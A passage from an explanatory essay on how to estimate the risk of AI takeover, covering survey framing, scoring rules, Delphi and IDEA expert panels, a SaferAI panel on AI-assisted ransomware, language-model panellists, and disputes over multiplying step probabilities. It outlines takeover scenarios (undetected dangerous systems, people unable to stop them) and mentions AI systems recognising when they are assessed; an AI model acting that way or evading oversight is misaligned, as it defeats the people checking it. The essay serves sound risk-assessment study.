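That test rules out enthusiasts as the source of the 5%, but sceptics like Dietterich may still be missing from the sample. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks the true share is lower. Suppose that 15 of 100 invited researchers reply, that 10% of the other 85 (8.5 people) would all have answered below 5%, and that the rest would have answered like the respondents. Including those sceptics moves the median of the whole group to about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which Grace says was still 5%. So the median would still be 5% with this many missing sceptics, but perhaps not with two or three times as many.

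Another team asked researchers an open question about AI instead, and most of the answers were about more immediate social problems than extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how its members read and sorted the thousands of written answers. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible with those of surveys that ask for probabilities, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation. But a probability question brings up extinction with people who would not have raised it themselves, and a poll about takeover can't avoid doing so.

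Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace partly agrees, saying that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She defends the survey as a response to the old claim that nobody in AI was worried. The answers are good evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. Splitting the scenario into steps would address van Erven's complaint by specifying how the disaster happens, but it would leave out other routes.

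### Percentages, odds and answer bands

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

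FRI changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the odds format and how much from the examples. Lightning may have served as an anchor, a starting figure that people adjust by too little. Someone who feels that extinction is less likely than a lightning death will give odds well below 1 in 300,000. The percentage format may have its own anchor, because people who think in whole numbers from 0 to 100 can hardly express small risks. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to four groups, one for each combination of format and examples.

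Grace doubts that this undermines the 5% in her own surveys. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be a tiny fraction rounded up. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, whereas she would expect them to give lower ones if the 5% came from the answer format. These are good arguments against a rounding error, but they are weaker against the possibility that people have no settled belief and answer according to how the question is asked.

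College graduates may also be easier to sway than specialists. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee argued that most of the tournament's experts had already thought through their views and that superforecasters are fluent in probability, so the format should affect both groups less. A reader agreed but said the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter enormously. Settling this would require experiments on experts and superforecasters.

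Asking about steps avoids part of the difficulty, since few people give any single step a minute probability. It also lets respondents check whether their answers are consistent. For six steps to multiply to 1 in 15 million, a respondent would have to give each of them about 6% on average. If someone gives 1 in 15 million for the whole outcome but 40% for each of six steps, which multiplies to 0.4%, the answers are inconsistent and at least one needs to be reconsidered.

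Organisers often offer bands such as "40–60%" or "over 90%" because ticking a box is quicker than choosing a number. The lost precision matters little for one question about an evenly balanced event, but much more when the answers are multiplied together. Six answers in the 40–60% band could multiply to anything between 0.4% and 4.7%. An analyst who used the midpoint each time would report 1.6% and might not notice the elevenfold range.

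The end bands lose even more information. "Over 90%" covers both a respondent who thinks a step has a 9% chance of failing and one who thinks it has a 0.1% chance, a ninetyfold difference. If all six answers are in that band, the product lies between 53% and 100%. "Under 10%" covers both 9% and 1 in 15 million, so if a respondent ticks it even once, the product has an upper limit but no useful lower limit. Organisers who want to multiply the answers should let people type a number, or at least divide the end bands much more finely than the middle ones.

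### Paying for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their highest expected score when they state what they really believe. For example, a tournament might pay $100 × (1 − p²) if the event does not happen and $100 × (1 − (1 − p)²) if it does, where p is the stated probability. Someone who believes the event has a 20% chance and says 20% can expect 0.8 × $96 + 0.2 × $36 = $84. Saying 0% would lower the expected prize to $80.

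If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to collect the $36. The expected payment for an honest answer is then only 0.8 × $96, or $76.80, and the forecaster does better by answering 0%. This is true whatever the forecaster believes, because forecasters can be paid only if people survive. They could still be paid after a takeover that left people alive, though they might have little use for the money. Rewards for questions about 2070 or 2100 would also come too late to matter to most respondents. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) gives slow feedback and the lack of good short-term substitutes as reasons why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly.

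In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed paying people to predict other people's forecasts. The organisers ask separate groups the same question and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's answer. They can pay as soon as both groups have answered, even if the event is a century away or could never be observed.

The method relies on each group expecting the other to aim for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone is trying to match careful strangers, the most accurate forecast is the natural choice. Karger and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different methods on questions whose answers later became known. Those trying to predict other forecasters'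 answers were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

That is encouraging, but the test used questions whose answers could be checked, and both groups could look for much the same evidence. On takeover risk, the groups may find it easiest to match each other by giving the answer one of them is known for. If forecasters know that superforecasters usually put extinction below 1%, they can earn the reward by repeating that figure without considering the question. The rule also penalises anyone who knows something that others don't. A respondent who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 3% will do better to answer 3%, so the data won't show the disagreement.

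Organisers can preserve the disagreement by asking respondents for their own probability and a prediction of the other group's, and paying only for the prediction. They must then label the two correctly. FRI once asked its AI panel to predict what share of the panel would later endorse a scenario, but reported the answers as probabilities of the scenario itself. It corrected the wording after readers objected. Organisers can also pay forecasters according to the outcome of a step that should resolve soon enough for them to be paid, such as Carlsmith's first premise, provided that they word it more precisely than he did.

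## Running a structured expert panel

Most of the polls described so far took one answer from each person. In a structured elicitation, the organisers follow a fixed procedure in which experts usually answer privately, learn what the others think and why, and then answer again. Engineers have long used such panels to estimate the chances of nuclear accidents, which are too rare to estimate from past records alone. A takeover poll could use the same procedures, but its experts would lack much of the data that experts in other fields rely on.

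### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The experts all read the same briefing, and each gives a probability with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the group agrees and disagrees, and of how the experts with outlying answers reached them. Everyone revises their estimate, and the rounds continue until the answers converge.

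Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful panellist to sway the others, and the written reasons can reveal that two people have understood a question differently. But answers can also converge because people dislike disagreeing with the group, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz call Delphi estimates "calibrated", but they tested calibration only on panels of language models.

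The method is also slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities. (The survey of 272 experts on AI's harms mentioned earlier was a Delphi study too.)

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, a modified form of Delphi, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four steps. Each expert first investigates the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, and a facilitator presses people for their reasons. Each expert then makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. Finally, the organisers aggregate the second estimates mathematically, so the panel doesn't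 have to agree on a figure.

For each quantity, the experts give four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Suppose two experts both give a range of 20% to 60% and a best guess of 30%, but one is 95% confident in the range and the other only 60%. Best guesses alone would not show that the second expert is much less certain.

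An expert's range can also change the number used when multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which is below their average when the range extends further above that value than below it. A common formula estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If an expert is certain the value lies between 20% and 60%, and their best guess is 30%, the average is about 33%. Over six such steps, multiplying the averages gives nearly twice the result of multiplying the best guesses, provided the expert's errors on different steps are unrelated.

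Murray and colleagues chose the four-part question because earlier work on IDEA recommends it as a way to reduce overconfidence, but they did not test whether it does. In an earlier study by Murray's group, two IDEA panels estimated the chance that criminals could develop a piece of malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, so at least one panel must have been wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more.

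### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Some panellists will estimate better than others, and organisers may want to give their answers more weight. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) reviews simple ways to set the weights. Equal weights treat everyone as equally knowledgeable, which is rarely true. Letting people rate their own expertise gives more weight to overconfident people, and women have tended to rate their expertise lower than men do.

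Roger Cooke's "classical method" weights experts by their performance on test questions. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Suppose each expert gives a 90% range for 20 such questions. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the right answer about 18 times, so someone whose ranges contain it only nine times is badly overconfident. Experts could include more of the right answers by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores what Cooke calls information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) explains that an expert's weight depends on both calibration and information.

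Test questions add a lot of work. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a panel of three neurologists who estimated five quantities for a clinical trial and also answered ten test questions. Two of the three had helped write the trial's funding application, and test questions that can expose general overconfidence may not expose wishful thinking about one's own project.

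The weights don't always make much difference. In a 2019 study, 22 ice-sheet experts estimated how far melting ice would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz found that equal weights gave about 120 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, close to the published median, which used Cooke's weights, though nobody will know until 2050 which was more accurate.

Cooke's method works only if skill at the test questions carries over to the real ones. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that suitable test questions are hard to choose even in ordinary applications. For a takeover poll, organisers could ask about past spending on computing or the scores of recent AI systems. Good answers would show that a panellist follows the field and knows the limits of their own knowledge. But they would be weak evidence that the panellist can judge whether governments could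 contain an AI system that was already seizing power.

### A panel on AI-assisted ransomware

The fullest recent example of experts estimating a scenario step by step comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They gave one of these to a human panel. In it, criminals of moderate skill break into a small company, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The model estimates yearly damage as follows:

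Damage = number of criminal groups × attacks per group × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The model had ten factors in all. The researchers started with estimates for a world without useful AI and asked how each factor would change as AI improved. They defined five levels of ability by picking tasks of increasing difficulty from standard hacking tests. Experts had to imagine that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and that the criminals had full access to that system.

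Ten factors at five levels make 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate has four parts, which makes 200 numbers plus written reasons per round, and the experts completed two rounds. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Between the two rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion of the first answers.

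The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable, while the spread of their probability estimates stayed about the same. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree. The discussion of the steps shows why their answers differed.

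| Step | Pattern of answers | What the discussion turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the network | Little change at first, then a jump | Which test tasks resembled a real break-in |
| Gaining wider access rights | Slight rise, with a wide spread at high ability | Whether AI helps much once the attacker is inside |
| Moving through the network | Large spread | Whether AI would do better than skilled humans already do |
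| Encrypting the data | Little change at first, then a steep rise | Whether anything except backups or strong detection software could stop such an attacker |
| Getting the ransom paid | Among the largest disagreements | Whether an AI that is good at hacking is also good at negotiating |

Some experts put the encryption step at nearly 100% for the most capable AI. They correctly treated the question as conditional, reasoning that an attacker who had completed all the earlier steps would know the company's systems well.

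Murray and colleagues tested whether the experts' ranges reflected their real uncertainty by checking whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the most unusual guesses and 0 if the two are unrelated. The experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some panellists were about as confident when their guesses were far from the average as when they were close to it. An unusual guess may still be right, however, and the whole panel could have been far from the truth.

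The discussion narrowed the spread of the panel's answers by about a quarter between the rounds, by Lorenz and Fritz's measure. Some answers suggested that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting estimate, apparently having overlooked that estimate, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability on one factor.

The researchers also simplified the conditions by asking experts to assume only the step immediately before, although the chain rule requires each answer to assume all the earlier steps. This is safe if no step can happen without all the ones before it. In Carlsmith's argument, however, people might deploy power-seeking systems (premise 4) even if safe ones were easy to build (making premise 3 false). Asking about premise 5 while assuming only premise 4 would therefore measure the wrong probability.

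### Language models as panellists

A panel that takes experts weeks or months to complete is hard to repeat, so SaferAI tried replacing the experts with language models, as did Lorenz and Fritz. Both gave each simulated panellist a different professional background, such as malware analyst or intelligence officer.

SaferAI's simulated panel gave probabilities close to the human panel's, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The two panels' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. A takeover chain contains only probabilities, but small gaps compound there too. Lowering each of six probabilities by 15% lowers their product by 62%.

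Lorenz and Fritz first tested language models on questions with known answers by asking panels of five simulated experts to predict how often various AI systems had succeeded on three sets of hacking tasks. The panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average success rate of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, so the panels' predictions had drawn on real information about those systems and tests. The ranges the panels gave were less reliable, containing the right answer in only 39% to 80% of cases.

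On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human panels by only 5 points on average. But those panels were 16.6 points apart, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. Agreement with one human panel means little when another would have given a different answer. The models differed more from the humans on questions about the distant future. For sea level in 2050 under strong warming, their medians were about half the human median, and for 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

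Respondents can easily miss a condition in a question, as happened in the ransomware test. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid *if* a victim pays, but most of the simulated experts began by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000 per successful attack. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Organisers of a takeover poll could likewise use language models to find ambiguous questions before any human sees them.

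A more basic weakness of language models as substitutes for human panellists is that their answers may not be independent. Simulated experts running on the same model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points in the second, so a panel of five is closer to one person answering five times than to five people. Models may also agree with humans because they were trained on what those humans wrote. On takeover risk, they could repeat published figures such as Carlsmith's, in which case their agreement with a human panel would add no evidence.

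### Whether anyone is an expert on takeover

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed how to quantify catastrophic AI risks. The participants thought useful estimates need people who know both the area of harm and how AI is developing, and that such people are very rare. Some suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, while others doubted general forecasting skill would be enough for such technical and novel questions. Some had concerns about using language models for this, though there was strong interest in testing them. Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to rely on AI systems to estimate the danger from AI, especially if more capable systems learn to recognise when someone is assessing them.

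Jackson and colleagues write that experts struggle to make informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate against. They add that scenarios in which humans lose control of AI have no historical analogues, which makes it harder to be sure that a set of scenarios covers the risk. Their participants were sceptical about adding detail to models when the data are this poor, because it can make guesses look precise. That is an argument against splitting a takeover into many small steps.

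Nobody has the kind of expertise in AI takeovers that a security specialist gains by investigating many break-ins and learning how each ended. Some people know a lot about particular steps, so organisers could give each step to a different panel, but each panel would then have to assume that the earlier steps had happened without having thought them through. Murray and colleagues kept the same experts throughout because estimating one factor often helps in estimating the next.

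Organisers can use the same procedure for takeover as for cyberattacks, collecting private first answers with written reasons, holding a discussion and then asking again. They can also borrow the idea of fixing the level of AI ability in the question, so that disagreements about the speed of progress don't affect answers about safety.

A takeover panel has no starting rate, whereas the ransomware panel could start from past attacks and estimate a change. Even the cybersecurity data are patchy, since criminals don't publish their failures and companies often hide attacks. The four-part question is also harder to interpret for a takeover. The success rate of ransomware attacks is a real frequency, so it makes sense to ask how confident someone is that it lies between 20% and 60%. A takeover will either happen or not, so a range around its probability can only describe how much the respondent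 thinks their answer might change with more information or thought.

Researchers can also check some cyberattack estimates directly. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing them with experiments that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Murray and colleagues tried a simpler check on one of the specialists who reviewed their work. They sent him 12 probabilities, having secretly replaced three with false ones backed by false justifications, and he objected to all three. He recognized them because he knew from experience roughly what the numbers should be. Nobody has that kind of experience with Carlsmith's fifth premise, so a reviewer would lack that basis for spotting a false figure.

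## Why multiplied step estimates may come out too low or too high

The chain rule is exact, so a multiplied estimate is wrong only when the steps are badly chosen or people misjudge their probabilities. Critics of the method think people's answers usually make the estimate too low. But psychologists have found that a detailed story can convince people too easily, which could make the estimate too high.

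### Yudkowsky's argument

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he argues that multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. He says people who try to assume this don't change their beliefs as much as they would if they saw those steps happen, and they also avoid probabilities near 100%, even for steps that are almost certain. In his view, both habits make the estimates too low, and every extra step lowers the product further, so anyone who wants a low number can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He adds that people forget about other routes to the outcome, which is the problem of disjunctive paths described earlier.

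His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, editor of the news and forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints a passage in which Silver explains that he assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which gives 1.6% for all six. Trump won the nomination in 2016.

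Yudkowsky wrote his post in early 2016, when Trump had survived four of the stages. Two more at 50% each should have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the last stages with Trump still a weak candidate, when a Trump who had already won in state after state would be much stronger.

This is only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it when the forecast was already going wrong. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed. A 2% forecast would have looked sensible for either of them. Silver concluded that 2% had been too low, but said that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). Raising the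 estimate for each of the six stages from 50% to 70% would have brought the forecast to 12%, which is within that range.

The low figure also has other explanations. Morris reports that Silver blamed the lack of a statistical model, since the 2% was just his "subjective odds" expressed as a percentage. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thought that clear signs had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond the data. Discounting the evidence can make a direct estimate wrong too.

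### Updating too little on earlier steps

A hidden common cause can make later steps much more likely once the first has happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. In her scenario, a takeover requires three failures: training produces a dangerous system, testing doesn't reveal the danger, and people can't stop the system once it acts. Each failure has an 80% chance if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Before anything has happened, she should give each failure a 50% chance.

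Out of 100 such cases, training would fail in 40 of the 50 where control is hard and in 10 of the 50 where it is easy. So if training fails, there is an 80% chance that control is hard and a 68% chance (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%) that testing also fails. If testing does fail, the chance that control is hard rises to about 94%, and the chance of the last failure rises to 76%.

| | Ignores earlier failures | Updates halfway | Updates fully |
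|---|---|---|---|
| Training fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Testing fails | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| People can't stop the system | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| All three | 12.5% | 19% | 26% |

A forecaster who updates on the earlier failures only half as much as she should could honestly say that she had answered conditionally, but her total would still be more than a quarter too low. The error grows with the number of steps. With six failures of the same kind, the correct total is 13%, but a forecaster who ignored the earlier failures would get 1.6%.

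*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people respond less to an event when they only suppose it than when they learn it happened. In one experiment, 60 Princeton University students answered questions about the states Bill Clinton won or lost in the 1992 presidential election. Twenty saw the real result in one state and estimated the chance of the same result in another. Another 20 only supposed the first result before estimating the second, and the last 20 estimated the second without any information about the first.

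| | Average answer | Average penalty for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Had no information about it | 51% | 0.29 |

The students' answers barely changed when they supposed the first result. The two states had the same result in 60% of the pairs, so the estimates of students who supposed the first result were 7 points too low on average, while the estimates of those who learned it were 4 points too high. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a person who always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.25.

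If someone's answers to the last five of Carlsmith's six premises were too low by the same proportion (53 instead of 60), the product would be about 54% of what it should be. Correcting Carlsmith's 5.1% for an error of that size would nearly double it, to 9.5%, but would leave most of the gap between his estimate and Soares's 77%. The comparison is speculative, since students who answered quickly about an old election may not make the same errors as specialists who have thought about AI for years.

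Supposing can also make answers less accurate without pushing them in one direction. In two other experiments, Zhao and colleagues showed students decks of cards, each card with an animal and a coloured square on it, and asked questions such as how likely a card was to be green if it showed a dog. Students who saw the animal and students who only supposed it gave nearly the same answers on average. But those who only supposed it were further from the right answer, missing by 16 points, compared with 9, in one experiment and by 21, compared with 13, in the other.

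Whether the error in a takeover chain makes the total too low or too high depends on how the steps are related. In the example above, each failure makes the next one more likely, so a respondent who updates too little on the earlier failures gets too low a total. But a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems (Carlsmith's fourth premise) might frighten governments into acting, which would make permanent disempowerment (his fifth) less likely. A respondent who forgot about that reaction would give the fifth premise too high a probability.

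### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

The table shows the total when a respondent gives every step the same probability.

| Answer for each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

Many people who think a step will probably happen would hesitate between answering 80% and 95%. Over ten steps, answering 80% each time gives a total probability of 11%, while answering 95% gives 60%. With a longer list, the answers may have to be higher than most people would dare to give. If an event has a 90% chance and someone divides it into 24 steps, the answers have to average about 99.6%. A respondent who says 95% each time gets 29% for the same event.

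Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this error. He read the market's 74% for Trump as roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the party convention. He wrote that those two estimates would have sounded overconfident without the market's support. One reader replied that he worried more about people who are too sure of conclusions from crude models. The two concerns are compatible, because cautious estimates for each step can produce an extreme overall probability.

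The same habit of avoiding extremes makes the total too high when a step is unlikely. Suppose three steps each have a right answer of 10%, which gives a total of 0.1%. Someone who says 25% for each will get 1.6%, about sixteen times too much. A sceptic who privately gives Carlsmith's fifth premise a 2% chance, but enters 10% to seem reasonable, makes her total five times higher. The habit therefore leads to underestimates only if most of the steps really are likely, which is usually what people disagree about.

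An estimate can also seem too low because a critic has misread the question. One critic of Carlsmith took his 80% for the second premise to be the chance that anybody would try to build AI agents, and 80% would be absurdly low for that. The premise is that there will be strong incentives to build systems that meet his full definition of APS. Another reader, who also thought Carlsmith's method had made the risk look too small, gave the premise 90% to 95% rather than 100% because some other design might prove more competitive. Changing the 80% to 95% raises Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 6.1%.

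### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky called a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In the post, Kaufman listed about 30 things that could go wrong with cryonics and estimated the chance that it would work, with a company freezing him after his death and people in the future reviving him. He answered the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

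Kaufman had stated in a footnote that each probability assumed none of the earlier failures had happened. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, applied only if society had not collapsed. He also accounted for earlier successes, giving a low probability to the simulation being too expensive because computing would probably be cheap if people could scan and simulate a frozen brain. He put the chance of another route, physically reviving the body, at under 0.1%.

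He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that middling answers to them gave a combined 75% chance of failure, and he reduced them in a later version. He denied having wanted a low answer. He had hoped cryonics would work, and had decided in advance to sign up if the total reached a certain probability.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprising successes as vividly as if one had seen them, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained how this could affect Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which gave him only about a 3% chance of being frozen successfully and staying frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival.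 Kaufman would have had to think of this and similar explanations, and adjust nearly every later number to account for them.

Other defenders point out that the chain rule holds for any number of steps, so a critic who objects to an estimate should be able to name a step that isn't necessary or an answer that doesn't take the earlier steps into account. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name makes splitting an event into stages sound like a mistake in itself. These defenders are right about the mathematics, but Yudkowsky's claim is about how people behave when they use the rule, and it could be true even if no single answer in a list looked obviously wrong.

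### Correlated answers among Carlsmith's reviewers

One blogger looked for signs of this behaviour in the answers of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. He calculated the correlation between the reviewers' probabilities for each pair of premises. More of the correlations were positive than would be expected by chance, according to a simple test. For example, reviewers who thought it would be hard to build safe systems also tended to think that power-seeking would end in disempowerment, even though they were told to assume the first premise was true when estimating the second. The blogger suggested that a general belief in sudden jumps could explain both answers.

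He warned readers to put almost no trust in the statistics. There were few reviewers, the correlations were not independent of one another, and he had left out one reviewer and filled in some figures for Soares, who had answered a shorter version.

Even solid correlations wouldn't prove that the reviewers had updated too little. In the three-failure example above, suppose one forecaster puts the chance that control is hard at 20% and another puts it at 80%. If both update perfectly, the first gives the training failure a 32% chance and, once it has happened, the testing failure a 50% chance. The second gives 68% and 76%. The second forecaster's numbers are higher both times, so the answers are correlated even though neither forecaster has made a mistake. The correlations suggest that reviewers have a general outlook that affects their answers on several premises, but they don't show how well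 the reviewers allowed for it.

The blogger also makes an argument that doesn't depend on these data. People usually estimate the risk of takeover because somebody else thinks it is high, so a sceptic who imagines the first three steps happening is imagining that the pessimists were right and she was wrong three times. She should then trust the pessimists more about the fourth step, even if she can't find the flaw in her own reasoning. This is hard because she has to use the same reasoning to estimate the fourth step.

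### Two disputed estimates

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied a series of conditional probabilities to argue that AI powerful enough to transform society is very unlikely to arrive by 2043. Moderate estimates can produce a result this low. Ten steps at 63% multiply to about 1%, as do six steps at 46%, so readers can't tell from the total alone whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had strong evidence against any particular step.

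A multiplied estimate can be about right, or even too high, when several of its steps are too low, because answers that are too high on other steps can offset them. For this reason, one critic's argument against the paper fails. He claimed that any estimate with six or more stages and a tiny result is at least 90% likely to be a severe underestimate. He supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the others as the conditions accumulate. These multiply to about 8%, which he took as the chance of a sound estimate. To support his claim, he needed to show that the errors are mostly in the same direction.

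A more recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk in five stages, each a way humanity could escape.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works if the earlier ones have failed | Remaining risk |
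|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice near misses and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who gets through three stages will probably get through the rest, whereas researchers might still make AI safe by better methods after ordinary training had failed.

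An alignment researcher replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that people can say they have conditioned on the earlier stages without having done it well. He objected especially to Bentham's Bulldog taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general estimate that ignores the details of the situation. He gave the example of someone who splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century, even though each one sounds optimistic. Soares's list of conditions for survival, described earlier, makes the risk look high in the same way.

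The stages in the table could well share a cause. If ordinary training had failed to make AI safe, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, so better methods would be more likely to fail too. Suppose this raises the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down from 40% to 60%. The total then triples to 7.8%. Bentham's Bulldog might answer that his numbers already allow for this. Both men agree that the estimate for each stage must assume the earlier failures, so calling the method a "fallacy" doesn't settle their argument. They disagree about how much a failure of ordinary training should change the estimates for the other stages.

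### The conjunction fallacy

Other experiments suggest that estimates of a scenario may be too high. Two or more things can't be more probable together than any of them is alone, and judging that they are is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority of participants thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. The participants included doctoral students with advanced training in probability and decision theory.

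Tversky and Kahneman also asked for forecasts of events in 1983. Half of each group estimated the chance of an outcome, and the other half estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

| Respondents | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 people at a forecasting congress, mostly professionals | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland |
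| The same people | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1%, after an earthquake in California |

Adding a condition should have lowered people's probability estimates, but in every case it raised them, seemingly because the two events were connected. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to both have had one and be over 55, 58% chose the combination. Only 29% did when the question was about one man having had a heart attack and an unrelated man being over 55.

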